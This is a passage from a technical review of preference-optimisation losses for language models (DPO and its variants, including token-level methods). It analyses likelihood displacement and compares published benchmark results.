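The table gives the change in each loss when both responses fall by 2, and the ratio $d_w/d_l$ afterwards. The total-probability row assumes that the two responses were equally probable under the reference model.

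| Loss | Setting | Change in loss | Ratio $d_w/d_l$ after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 0 | 1 |
| DPO-Positive | λ = 5 | +0.256 | 6 |
| DPO with an SFT term | λ = 0.2 | +0.400 | 5.4 |
| C2-DPO, log-probabilities | λ = 0.0002 | +0.003 | 1.07 |
| C2-DPO, total probability | λ = 0.0002 | +0.0005 | 1.01 |
| DPO-Shift | f = 0.95 | +0.005 | 1.05 |
| SquaredPO | none | −0.548 | 0.07 |

Dividing the SFT term by the response's length, as Pang and colleagues did in their GSM8K experiment, makes its effect much smaller. For a 200-token response, the increase shrinks to 0.002 and the ratio to 1.02. But the SFT push stays constant as the margin grows, while DPO's weakens. At these settings, the two are equal at a margin of 4.6, where the ratio is 2.

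C2-DPO's penalty is tiny here because λ is small, but it grows with the square of the fall in log-probability. In the Pythia run described earlier, DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 and of rejected ones by 26.35. For a pair with those changes, the log-probability penalty would be 0.29, more than the DPO loss of 0.21 at β = 0.1, and the ratio would be about 9.

DPO-Shift's ratio is always $1/f$, so with $f = 0.95$ it stays at about 1.05. When the two responses have large, nearly parallel gradients, their pushes mostly cancel, and even a 5% imbalance can outweigh what remains. Yang and colleagues found that the two responses' gradients had a positive inner product in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs for an SFT version of Llama 3 8B. They also tried $f = 1.05$, which weights the rejected response more heavily than DPO does, and the model soon produced unreadable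 text.

A loss can also make the two pushes independent. In DIL-BCE, one of the losses in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, the upward push depends only on the preferred response's score and the downward push only on the rejected response's. When both scores fall, the upward push gets stronger and the downward push weaker. Even so, the range above depends on the current gradients, and the paper notes that training may enter it only after an early stage.

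### Why SquaredPO's loss falls

In the test case, SquaredPO's loss drops from 0.551 to 0.003 when both responses become less likely, because the factor $e^{-\Delta}$ magnifies the more negative log-ratio more. After the fall, the preferred response's log-ratio of −1 counts as −2.7, and the rejected response's −3 counts as −60. The remaining gradient also pushes the rejected response down about 15 times as hard as it pushes the preferred one up.

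This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rising β pulls the preferred response back. SquaredPO does reduce displacement in practice, but its formula suggests this may be because it stops training on a pair early. At the β = 0.01 that Pipano and colleagues used, DPO needs a log-probability gap of 300 to reach a margin of 3. If the preferred response's log-probability hasn't changed, SquaredPO reaches the same margin when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by only about 4.3, and the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ is then below 0.05.

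The loss raises the probability of a preferred response if it has fallen further than that of the rejected one. With log-ratios of −3 and −1, the upward push on the preferred response is about 15 times the downward push on the rejected one. However, the quantity $\Delta e^{-\Delta}$ peaks at $\Delta = 1$, so the loss lowers the preferred response's probability once it is more than 2.7 times its value under the reference model. For a 200-token response, that limit allows an average gain of only 0.005 in log-probability per token.

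### Higher probability and better output

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that give preferred responses higher probability also write better answers. They trained Cohere's Command R models (7 and 35 billion parameters) using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings of each method. The training data were UltraFeedback and a larger dataset that also covered code, safety and tool use. During training, they recorded the log-probability of held-out preferred responses and had the model answer 433 prompts. A reward model then scored the answers against those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

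Answers did not reliably improve when preferred responses became more probable or when the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew. With DPO and IPO, very large gaps went with worse answers after about 1,000 steps. For both model sizes, a quadratic curve predicted answer quality from preferred log-probability with about 25% less error than a straight line, as expected if the best level lies somewhere in the middle. Higher probability went with better recall of facts, while slightly lower probability went with more varied output and better results on new prompts.

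These are correlations across checkpoints that also differ in method, settings and length of training, so they don't show what would happen if only the preferred response's probability changed. But they are evidence against treating that probability as a measure of quality.

Shi and colleagues suggest watching the model's next-token distribution instead. Their first warning sign is a fall in entropy among the ten most likely tokens. As preferred responses lose probability, their tokens at first remain among the most likely, but the gap between them and other tokens narrows, so entropy rises. If entropy then falls, probability has become concentrated on other tokens. The second sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens, which makes random choices more common and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer.

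### What happened when only the weight changed

The DPO-Shift experiments come closer to changing only the probability level, because runs on the same model differ only in $f$. With a smaller $f$, the model gave preferred responses a higher probability on test data but ranked fewer pairs correctly. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10, judged by GPT-4o, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
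|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.65 | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |

The lowest $f$, which did most to keep up the probability of the preferred responses, gave DPO-Shift its worst MT-Bench score with both models. Mild settings did about as well as DPO and sometimes better. Of the 16 schedules Yang and colleagues tried, seven beat DPO with Llama (best score 6.74) and three with Qwen (best score 7.04). MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and with so many schedules a few would probably beat DPO by chance.

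The paper's other evidence for better output is partly another measure of displacement. At $f = 0.95$, perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so the log-probability of the preferred responses was higher by 1.45 per token, or 289 over 200 tokens. This is weak evidence of quality, since at the same setting DPO-Shift scored slightly below DPO on MT-Bench with Llama and tied with it with Qwen. DPO-Shift also won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge model's instructions included rating how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method designed to keep such answers probable.

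Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, replace the fixed $f$ with a weight that changes during training, for models that handle images as well as text. They set a target τ proportional to the combined length of the two responses, and multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{r_w - \tau}{r_l}, \quad \text{limited to between 0 and 1}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two implicit rewards. While the margin is below the target, the weight is 1 and training is the same as DPO. Once the margin passes the target, the push on the rejected response weakens. With a target of 2 and rewards of 0.5 and −3, for example, the weight is 0.5. If both rewards then fall by 1, the weight rises to 0.63, so a common fall strengthens the push on the rejected response. ACPO therefore limits displacement by easing off on pairs that are already well separated, much as SquaredPO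 seems to, and doesn't hold the level itself. Huang and colleagues report that it stopped the fall in preferred rewards and generally beat DPO, DPO-Shift and other methods on tests of hallucination and general ability. They used two InternVL3 models and about 320,000 pairs of their own.

### Less displacement, similar benchmark scores

SquaredPO also shows that displacement and quality are only loosely connected. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preferred and rejected summaries of Reddit posts for four passes through the data. With SquaredPO, preferred responses still lost probability on average, but much less than with DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% kept losing it in every later pass under DPO, compared with only 4.2% under SquaredPO.

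After one pass through the training data, holding up the probability of whole responses made almost no difference to benchmark scores. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO, and their MT-Bench scores were 7.924 and 7.925. A difference appeared only with longer training. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to those of the model before training. The middle column is χPO, the method from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*.

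| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

With repeated training, the DPO model became much worse than the starting model, but the SquaredPO model didn't. That is an advantage when nobody knows in advance when to stop training. But the SquaredPO model's summaries were never clearly better than the starting model's. A loss that keeps a model close to its starting point would prevent both displacement and decline without teaching the model much. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and say that tuning them for SquaredPO might improve its results.

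C2-DPO has stronger results on output quality. Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare answers to 200 held-out prompts. All four versions they tried beat DPO, and the log-probability versions did best. Those versions also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO, and beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. But with λ at only 0.0002, C2-DPO restrains large falls shared by both responses and hardly affects small ones. In the first version of their paper, Asadi and colleagues conclude that raising the preferred response's probability doesn't always give the best model, and that the best results usually come from making some unseen answers more probable. This agrees with the refusal experiment described earlier, in which filtering the data produced more refusals than adding an SFT term did, even though the preferred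 responses lost probability.

### Stable preferred responses and a damaged skill

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) reported that a model lost a skill even though an SFT term kept the probability of the preferred responses almost exactly at its starting level. Yuan took Qwen3.5-4B, already fine-tuned for work with company financial filings, and trained it on 549 pairs using length-normalised DPO with β at 0.5 and an SFT term with a weight of 0.5, updating only 0.034% of the parameters. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred response was a detailed analysis of around 200 words, and the rejected one was a shortened version without its figures and dates. In the rest, the preferred response was a correct tool call, and the rejected one named the wrong tool.

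By the end, the average log-ratio per token was +0.05 for preferred responses and −14.2 for rejected ones. The preferred responses had hardly moved, while the rejected ones had become more than a million times less probable per token. (These figures are for the compressed 4-bit weights used in training. With uncompressed weights, the margin was about 3 instead of 7.)

Yuan tested three skills on 160 questions each, before and after training, and averaged the results over eight runs. The last column gives the change in the correct answer's log-probability per token, measured with uncompressed weights.

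| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.8% | 95.2% | −1.04 |
| Assign one of five labels to a request | 93.8% | 63.6% | −1.47 |

Labelling accuracy fell in every run, ending between 49% and 77%. Some of the errors were labels that don't exist, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These peaked at 20% of answers when the margin was about 3, then fell to 11%. The share of answers with a valid but wrong label rose from 15% early in training to 26%.

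The SFT term protects only the responses it trains on. The preferred responses in the pairs didn't lose probability, but correct labels did, and none of the pairs involved labelling. Lack of coverage can't fully explain this, because none of the pairs involved extraction either, and the model kept that skill. Yuan suggests that correct labels lost probability because a one-label answer has little in common with the long analyses preferred in the data, but this is hard to test with only three tasks. Probability was also a poor guide to accuracy. Correct tool calls lost over two thirds as much log-probability per token as correct labels, but tool-call accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points.

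The study had no run without the SFT term, so it can't show whether the term reduced the damage, increased it or had no effect. It does show that keeping the preferred response's probability steady isn't enough to preserve a model's other abilities.

Yuan also cites a controlled comparison by Li, from earlier in 2026, in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about small gains like DPO-Shift's.

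### The tokens inside each response

All five methods calculate their loss from the total log-probabilities of the two responses, so they do not determine how the change in each response's log-probability is divided among its tokens. In the earlier example, the preferred response (a, b, c) reaches a probability of 0.15 if the probability of b rises from 0.4 to 0.6 or if that of c rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and each of the five losses has the same value either way.

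The SFT term comes closest to controlling individual token probabilities, because its lowest possible value requires every token of the preferred response to have a probability of 1. Training stops far short of that, so a refusal can still keep its total log-probability while "cannot" becomes much less likely, if the polite sentences after it become more predictable.

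## Does constraining or weighting individual tokens help?

Token-level variants of DPO change how individual tokens enter the loss. Some add a KL divergence at each position, some give tokens different weights, and one compares the two responses position by position. Most of them still reduce each pair of responses to a single number, so they change which tokens training pushes hardest but don't determine any token's final probability.

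### A KL term at each position

TDPO, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats every context as a separate choice. The model should favour next tokens with a high advantage, meaning that they lead to more reward than the reference model's average next token, but it pays a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, give the relation between the best model $\pi^*$ and the advantage of token $z$ in context $s$:

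$$A(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The KL term appears because advantages average to zero under the reference model, while the log-ratios average to minus this divergence. Adding up the advantages over each response gives TDPO's margin, which Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, write in an equivalent form:

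$$m = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \beta(K_w - K_l), \qquad K = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The loss is still $-\log\sigma(m)$. Since each KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, the loss can now depend on tokens that appear in neither response. But it depends on them only through the difference $K_w - K_l$, so both divergences can grow by the same amount without increasing the loss.

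The four models with the same DPO loss also have the same TDPO loss. In models (i), (iii) and (iv), all the changes occur at the start or after token a. Both responses share those contexts, so the changes add the same divergence to $K_w$ and $K_l$, which cancels. In model (ii), token c rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and token e falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the other tokens keep their proportions, each change adds a divergence of 0.223, one to $K_w$ and the other to $K_l$, so these cancel too.

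The extra term also only weakly discourages extreme log-ratios on individual tokens. Suppose a rejected token has a log-ratio of −10, which adds 10β to the margin. If the token started at a probability of 0.5, the divergence at that position subtracts 4.65β. If it started at 0.01, the divergence subtracts only 0.09β, and DPO pushes unlikely rejected tokens hardest.

In this form the loss even rewards drift along the preferred response, because a larger $K_w$ widens the margin. TDPO's second version multiplies the KL difference by a weight α and treats $K_w$ as a constant when computing the gradient. Training then opposes any change in the next-token distribution along the rejected response, including in the opening it shares with the preferred response. This is a token-level constraint, but it weakens as the margin grows and doesn't cover contexts that occur only in the preferred response.

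### Giving tokens different weights

Most other token-level methods multiply each token log-ratio, written $q_t$ here, by a weight $\omega_t$:

$$m = \beta \sum_t \omega_t^w q_t^w - \beta \sum_t \omega_t^l q_t^l$$

DPO sets every weight to 1. Llama 3's masking of formatting tokens and Se-DPO's changing credits both fit this formula. SePO trains only on selected tokens, and drops the reference model from its loss. TIS-DPO uses importance weights and adds a weighted KL term. SparsePO learns two masks, $\mu_1$ for the log-ratios and $\mu_2$ for the divergences, so a response's score becomes

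$$\beta \sum_t \Big[ \mu_1(y_t)\, q_t + \mu_2(y_t)\, \mathrm{KL}_t \Big]$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_t$ is TDPO's divergence at position $t$. Setting both masks to 1 gives TDPO, and setting $\mu_2$ to 0 instead gives DPO.

The loss still depends on one total per pair, so none of these weights sets a target for an individual token's probability. A token with zero weight is less constrained than under DPO, because its probability can change by any amount without affecting the loss. Nguyen and colleagues similarly criticize TDPO and TIS-DPO, which they describe as redistributing a whole-response signal across positions.

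Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, compute their weights from the similarity of tokens in the two responses. Their method, OTPO, first measures the distance $M_{ij}$ between the hidden states of preferred token $i$ and rejected token $j$. It then chooses a table of non-negative numbers $\Gamma_{ij}$ that makes

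$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij}$$

small, with one penalty that controls how concentrated the table is and another that keeps its row and column totals near 1. A preferred token's weight is its row total and a rejected token's weight is its column total. Tokens with a close match in the other response therefore get more weight. Finally, OTPO rescales the weights so that each response's total equals the length of the shorter response.

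The last step appears to matter most. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with and without each part of the method, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Token weights | Total weight of each response | Length-corrected win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (DPO) | Its own length | 48.14% | 51.52% |
| Optimal transport | Its own length | 48.51% | 52.12% |
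| Equal | The shorter length | 52.60% | 46.36% |
| Optimal transport (OTPO) | The shorter length | 53.37% | 47.58% |

Equalising the totals raised the length-corrected rate by 4.46 points, while the optimal-transport weights alone raised it by 0.37. The weights may have little effect because they are close to uniform. In the paper's example about the capital of France, the preferred answer's weights range from 0.84 to 1.48. "The" has the highest weight, and the comma after "Paris" has a slightly higher weight than "Paris".

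In the other three combinations of model and dataset, OTPO's length-corrected win rate beat DPO's by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The gap was larger on summarisation, where OTPO won 71.9% of 256 comparisons with the base model and DPO won 54.7%. But any summary over a set length counted as a loss, so this test also rewards controlling length.

### Where the weights come from

Weighting tokens can help only if the weights contain information about which tokens matter. OTPO gives more weight to the parts on which two responses agree, assuming that these are the most relevant to the question. *TD-DPO* (Lai, Lai et al., 2026) assumes the opposite and gives more weight to the tokens on which the responses differ.

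Lai and colleagues have a good reason, because they built their pairs to make the differences meaningful. They wanted to stop models from agreeing with mistakes made by autistic children in therapy dialogues. GPT-4.1 edited a model's reply as little as possible to remove or introduce this fault. The edited words therefore provide outside evidence of where the fault lies, which an ordinary preference pair lacks.

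*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* notes that SePO gets its token scores from a model already trained with DPO. This is circular because that model learned from the same kind of whole-response labels. In the pair where "Canberra, certainly" is preferred to "Sydney, perhaps", the first DPO model might assign 0.5 of the margin to the city and 1.5 to the adverb. Selecting the highest-scoring token would then keep the adverb and drop the city, so the second model would train only on the first model's mistake.

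The scores may still be useful if the first model has learned from varied pairs that cities matter more than adverbs, because selecting tokens by score then removes some of the noise from the others. But if the first model learned a wrong pattern, the second round adds no evidence to correct it. SparsePO needs no separate scoring model because it learns its masks during preference training, but whole-response labels are still its only evidence of which tokens matter.

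### Masking frequent tokens

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* uses word counts instead, which need no labels and no model. In Anthropic's comparisons of assistant replies, tokenized with the Qwen tokenizer, 69 token types make up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair. The concentration is weaker in UltraFeedback responses, where 50 to 53 types, depending on the tokenizer, make up 36 to 41% of all tokens and 47 to 52% of shared tokens.

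Here, tokens are "in common" if they occur anywhere in both responses. The text before them usually differs, so they don't cancel as a shared opening does.

The paper then tests whether frequent tokens help to distinguish better responses from worse ones. For UltraFeedback with Llama 3's tokenizer, it compares how often each token type occurs in preferred and rejected responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average imbalance is 0.013 for frequent types and 0.141 for the rest. This exaggerates the difference, because a type that occurs only once always scores 1. A fairer measure is whether an imbalance found in one set of pairs recurs in another. It is also lower for frequent types (0.0003) than for the rest (0.0016), but a token's identity alone predicts little in either group.

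A second test deletes words and uses a frozen reward model, PairRM, to choose the better response. The table shows how often its choice matched the human label.

| Text given to the reward model | Agreement with human labels | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full responses | 67.8% | 1.90 |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% | 0.09 |
| Frequent tokens removed | 61.4% | 0.97 |
| As many random tokens removed | 56.7% | 0.60 |

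The 51.7% is close to chance, but reward models don't normally score anything like a string of commas and articles, so the last two rows are better evidence. Removing frequent tokens lowered agreement by 6.4 points, compared with 11.1 for random tokens, so frequent tokens seem to carry some information, but less than average.

The resulting method, Frequency-hard DPO, counts tokens in the first 4,000 training pairs and drops every type above a frequency of $\tau = 0.002$ from the margin:

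$$m = \beta \left[ \sum_t \mathbf{1}[f(y_t^w) \le \tau]\, q_t^w - \sum_t \mathbf{1}[f(y_t^l) \le \tau]\, q_t^l \right]$$

Here $f$ is a token type's share of all response tokens. The masked tokens stay in the model's input and in the softmax. The mask also changes the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ for the whole pair, because masked tokens no longer count towards the margin $m$.

At this threshold the mask removes about 50 token types, mostly function words, punctuation, formatting marks and line breaks. The lists from the UltraFeedback audit, which used the same threshold on longer texts, also contain the end-of-sequence token and several digits. For Qwen2.5, which writes numbers one digit at a time, they include every digit from 0 to 5. The false offer of $250,000 in the altered summary described earlier uses only those digits, so such a mask would ignore the numerical error.

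### What the mask does to gradients and scores

The paper also tests whether masking reduces gradient entanglement between the two responses. At several saved checkpoints of a DPO run, it computes the gradient of each response's log-probability twice, once from all tokens and once from only the unmasked tokens. The average cosine similarity between the preferred and rejected gradients was lower with the mask at every checkpoint.

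This doesn't show that the preferred response would gain probability. Write $g_w$ for the gradient of the whole preferred response, and $\tilde g_w$ and $\tilde g_l$ for the gradients from the unmasked tokens. A small masked step raises the preferred response only if

$$g_w \cdot \tilde g_l < g_w \cdot \tilde g_w$$

The condition still includes the full gradient $g_w$ because masked tokens are part of the response, and they can lose probability when training on other tokens changes the shared parameters. The cosine between $\tilde g_w$ and $\tilde g_l$ leaves out this effect.

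To test the method's output, the researchers sampled five responses per UltraFeedback prompt from each model and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. The tables give the results with uncertainty estimates. TGDPO, another token-level method, guides DPO with token rewards.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Method | Reward model score | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard |
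|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.231 ± 0.045 | 8.43 ± 0.06 | 49.72 ± 0.65% | 52.1 ± 0.65% |
| SimPO | 1.180 ± 0.055 | 8.15 ± 0.07 | 47.80 ± 0.72% | 51.6 ± 0.69% |
| TGDPO | 1.275 ± 0.045 | 8.42 ± 0.06 | 51.40 ± 0.65% | 52.8 ± 0.64% |
| TDPO | 1.220 ± 0.051 | 8.48 ± 0.06 | 49.90 ± 0.71% | 53.0 ± 0.55% |
| SparsePO | 1.255 ± 0.053 | 8.46 ± 0.06 | 51.10 ± 0.63% | 52.6 ± 0.51% |
| SePO | 1.245 ± 0.055 | 8.40 ± 0.07 | 50.60 ± 0.68% | 52.3 ± 0.65% |
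| Frequency mask | 1.308 ± 0.052 | 8.53 ± 0.06 | 52.78 ± 0.46% | 53.4 ± 0.59% |

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Reward model score | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.15 ± 0.06 | 7.66 ± 0.07 | 50.43 ± 0.72% | 34.9 ± 0.68% |
| SimPO | 1.95 ± 0.06 | 7.60 ± 0.07 | 48.50 ± 0.77% | 32.8 ± 0.73% |
| TGDPO | 2.17 ± 0.05 | 7.75 ± 0.07 | 52.00 ± 0.64% | 35.2 ± 0.62% |
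| TDPO | 2.14 ± 0.06 | 7.85 ± 0.06 | 50.00 ± 0.71% | 35.0 ± 0.66% |
| SparsePO | 2.17 ± 0.05 | 7.80 ± 0.07 | 51.40 ± 0.67% | 35.4 ± 0.59% |
| SePO | 2.13 ± 0.06 | 7.72 ± 0.06 | 50.70 ± 0.69% | 35.1 ± 0.72% |
| Frequency mask | 2.20 ± 0.06 | 7.89 ± 0.07 | 53.06 ± 0.63% | 36.5 ± 0.48% |

The mask scores best in every column, but only its AlpacaEval gains over DPO are clear for both models. If the uncertainties are standard errors, those gains are 3.8 and 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. The ratios are 1.5 and 1.9 on Arena-Hard, and about 1 or less on the reward model score. The mask's lead over TGDPO on AlpacaEval is less than twice the standard error of the difference for both models.

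With Llama, masking about 25 token types lowered the AlpacaEval score to 48.15%, and masking about 100 lowered it to 42.70%, both below DPO's score. This is odd because if frequent tokens only add noise, masking the 25 most frequent should already help a little.

Two control runs give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. One masked 50 random types and scored 50.18%, and the other masked 50 rare types and scored 49.55%. Neither mask would cover many positions, so both runs are close to repeats of DPO, and both scored within a point of its 50.43%. The gain at 50 types and the losses at smaller and larger mask sizes are therefore probably more than luck, so anyone using the mask would need to tune its size carefully.

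The controls don't show that frequency is the right criterion, either. A random mask would need about 21,000 types to match the frequent types' share of response tokens. The researchers built such masks to compare word counts, but a fair test would also require training a model with one.

### A preference at every position

Nguyen and colleagues change the preference model itself. Their method, TBPO, compares the token at position $t$ of the preferred response with the token at position $t$ of the rejected one. Each token's score is the reward expected if the model writes it and the reference model then finishes the response. The margin at that position is

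$$m_t = \beta \big[ q_t^w - q_t^l + \log Z(s_t^w) - \log Z(s_t^l) \big]$$

where $s_t^w$ and $s_t^l$ are the two contexts. The $Z$ terms cancel in DPO, but here the contexts usually differ after the first few tokens, so TBPO has to estimate the difference. One version trains a small network to predict $\log Z$, and the other replaces it with an estimated KL divergence.

The simplest loss in their family averages the usual logistic loss over positions:

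$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \sigma(m_t), \qquad T = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|)$$

Their experiments use a related function that can give more or less emphasis to positions where the model is already confident.

The $Z$ terms let the model credit an earlier token for a later advantage. In the example about Australia's capital, with β = 1, the value of the text is 1 after "Canberra" and 0 after "Sydney". At the next position, the $Z$ terms alone give a margin of 1, so the probabilities of the following tokens don't need to change. Without the $Z$ terms, the loss would keep raising the probabilities of the tokens after "Canberra" relative to those after "Sydney".

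TBPO's loss depends on how the margin is divided among positions, not just on the total. Two positions with margins of 1 and 1 have an average loss of 0.31, while margins of 2 and 0 give 0.41. DPO assigns both cases the same loss. But each position's margin $m_t$ is still a difference, so the preferred and rejected tokens there can both lose probability. The training signal at each position also comes from the label on the whole pair, because no one has judged the positions individually, and it may compare a comma in one response with a digit in the other.

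Nguyen and colleagues prove that the loss recovers the best model for TDPO's objective if the model is flexible enough and the data covers every possible pair of context and token. Ordinary DPO also determines every token's probability when comparisons link all the responses, so the theorem doesn't show that TBPO has an advantage on sparse data. Evidence for that has to come from experiments. The table shows average scores on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

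| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO without the context correction | not reported | 68.37 |
| TBPO, learned correction | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO, KL correction | 60.73 | 70.50 |

The largest consistent gain was in mathematics. On GSM8K, the version with a learned correction beat DPO by 4.5 points with Mistral and 4.7 with Llama. Both gains were more than twice the standard error of the difference. The standard errors account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

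TBPO also truncates the longer response to the length of the shorter one. POET adds the same truncation to ordinary DPO and substantially improved AlpacaEval scores, and OTPO's gain came mostly from equalising lengths. Running DPO on truncated responses would show how much of TBPO's gain depends on having a preference at every position.

### Twenty variants compared

Researchers usually test their own method against others they had less reason to tune. Results for the same method also vary between papers. In the table above, TDPO beat DPO by an average of 1.7 points with Llama but lost by 0.9 with Mistral. In the frequency-mask experiments, its AlpacaEval scores were almost the same as DPO's. When Lai and colleagues used OTPO as a baseline, a human expert rated it 1.1 points worse than DPO on one model, and 1.1 and 3.3 points better on two others.

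Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran the more controlled comparison that Yuan cites. Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on pairs of its own solutions to GSM8K problems, using 20 losses, including DPO, with five runs each. All runs used the same code, data and optimiser, and each loss used its published default settings. Li compared each of the other 19 losses with DPO and counted a difference as significant only if $p < 0.0026$.

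| Loss | GSM8K accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16% | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| DPO | 49.76% | | |
| SimPO | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss matters little and that developers can safely use ordinary DPO.

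The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across runs. With five runs each, a variant with the same spread would have to beat DPO by about 6 points to pass the corrected test. Li says the design had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but even ORPO's 4.12-point difference didn't pass the test. The runs may not have been fully independent, since for 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five runs ended at exactly the same training loss.

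The two highest-scoring variants, DPO-Positive and ORPO, both support the preferred response's probability. DPO-Positive uses a penalty, and ORPO includes SFT in its loss. This fits the earlier GSM8K experiment with an SFT term, but neither variant's result passed Li's threshold.

Li's result isn't evidence that token-level methods fail, because the comparison included none of the methods described here. It also covered only one small model and one kind of task, so it may generalise poorly. In Li's results across model sizes, SimPO was the worst of five offline methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion.

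### Do these methods prevent displacement?

The main evidence for the frequency mask, OTPO and TBPO is benchmark scores and judged comparisons, which don't show whether preferred responses kept their probability. TD-DPO has the most direct test of token changes. Lai and colleagues found that ordinary DPO shifted the probability of the end-of-sequence token and changed the tokens shared by both responses more than TD-DPO did. Both changes occurred alongside repetition and overlong answers.

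TD-DPO's loss gives a plausible reason. It weights only the rejected response, with a factor $\alpha_{\text{diff}}$ above 1 for edited tokens and $\alpha_{\text{shared}}$ below 1 for shared ones. A shared opening therefore no longer cancels. Its tokens have a net coefficient of

$$\beta\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{shared}})$$

in the margin, which is positive, so training raises their probability. The edited rejected tokens get a stronger downward push than in DPO, which could increase squeezing if they are already unlikely.

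TD-DPO also improved behaviour. The human expert judged that 89.0 to 92.9% of its replies avoided endorsing the child's mistake or following an evasive change of subject, compared with 79.7 to 87.9% for DPO. The test had 182 dialogues, and the preferred and rejected replies averaged only about 14 characters. Long responses that differ in many unrelated ways would be a much harder test.

OTPO may affect displacement because its token weights add up to the same total for both responses. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 200, and every token loses 0.05 in log-probability. Under DPO with β at 0.1, the margin rises by 0.5, so training can lower the loss by making every token less probable. With OTPO's weights, both responses' weighted log-probabilities fall by 5 and the margin doesn't change. If the preferred response is the longer one, DPO penalises a uniform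 fall, and OTPO removes that penalty.

Token weighting can also make a model's predictions more concentrated. On 100 held-out prompts, Nguyen and colleagues found that TIS-DPO had the lowest entropy of the methods they compared and its answers varied the least, while TBPO's answers varied more than DPO's. Low entropy is consistent with squeezing, but it could also mean that the model has concentrated probability on good answers.

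*TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) adds a penalty outside the DPO loss, so it can't cancel against the other response. The penalty averages $\max(0, q_t)$, or a smoothed version of it, over rejected tokens whose log-ratios are unusually high (above a threshold). This constrains individual tokens, but only against becoming more probable. It doesn't act on the preferred response, so it can't directly prevent displacement.

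The threshold may also stop selecting tokens during ordinary training. It equals the median penalty in the response plus a multiple of the typical distance from that median. With the unsmoothed function, the median and the typical distance are both zero once more than half of the rejected tokens have lost probability, so every token passes. The penalty is still nonzero only for tokens that have gained probability, but their total is now divided by the length of the whole response, so one bad token in a long response has little effect.
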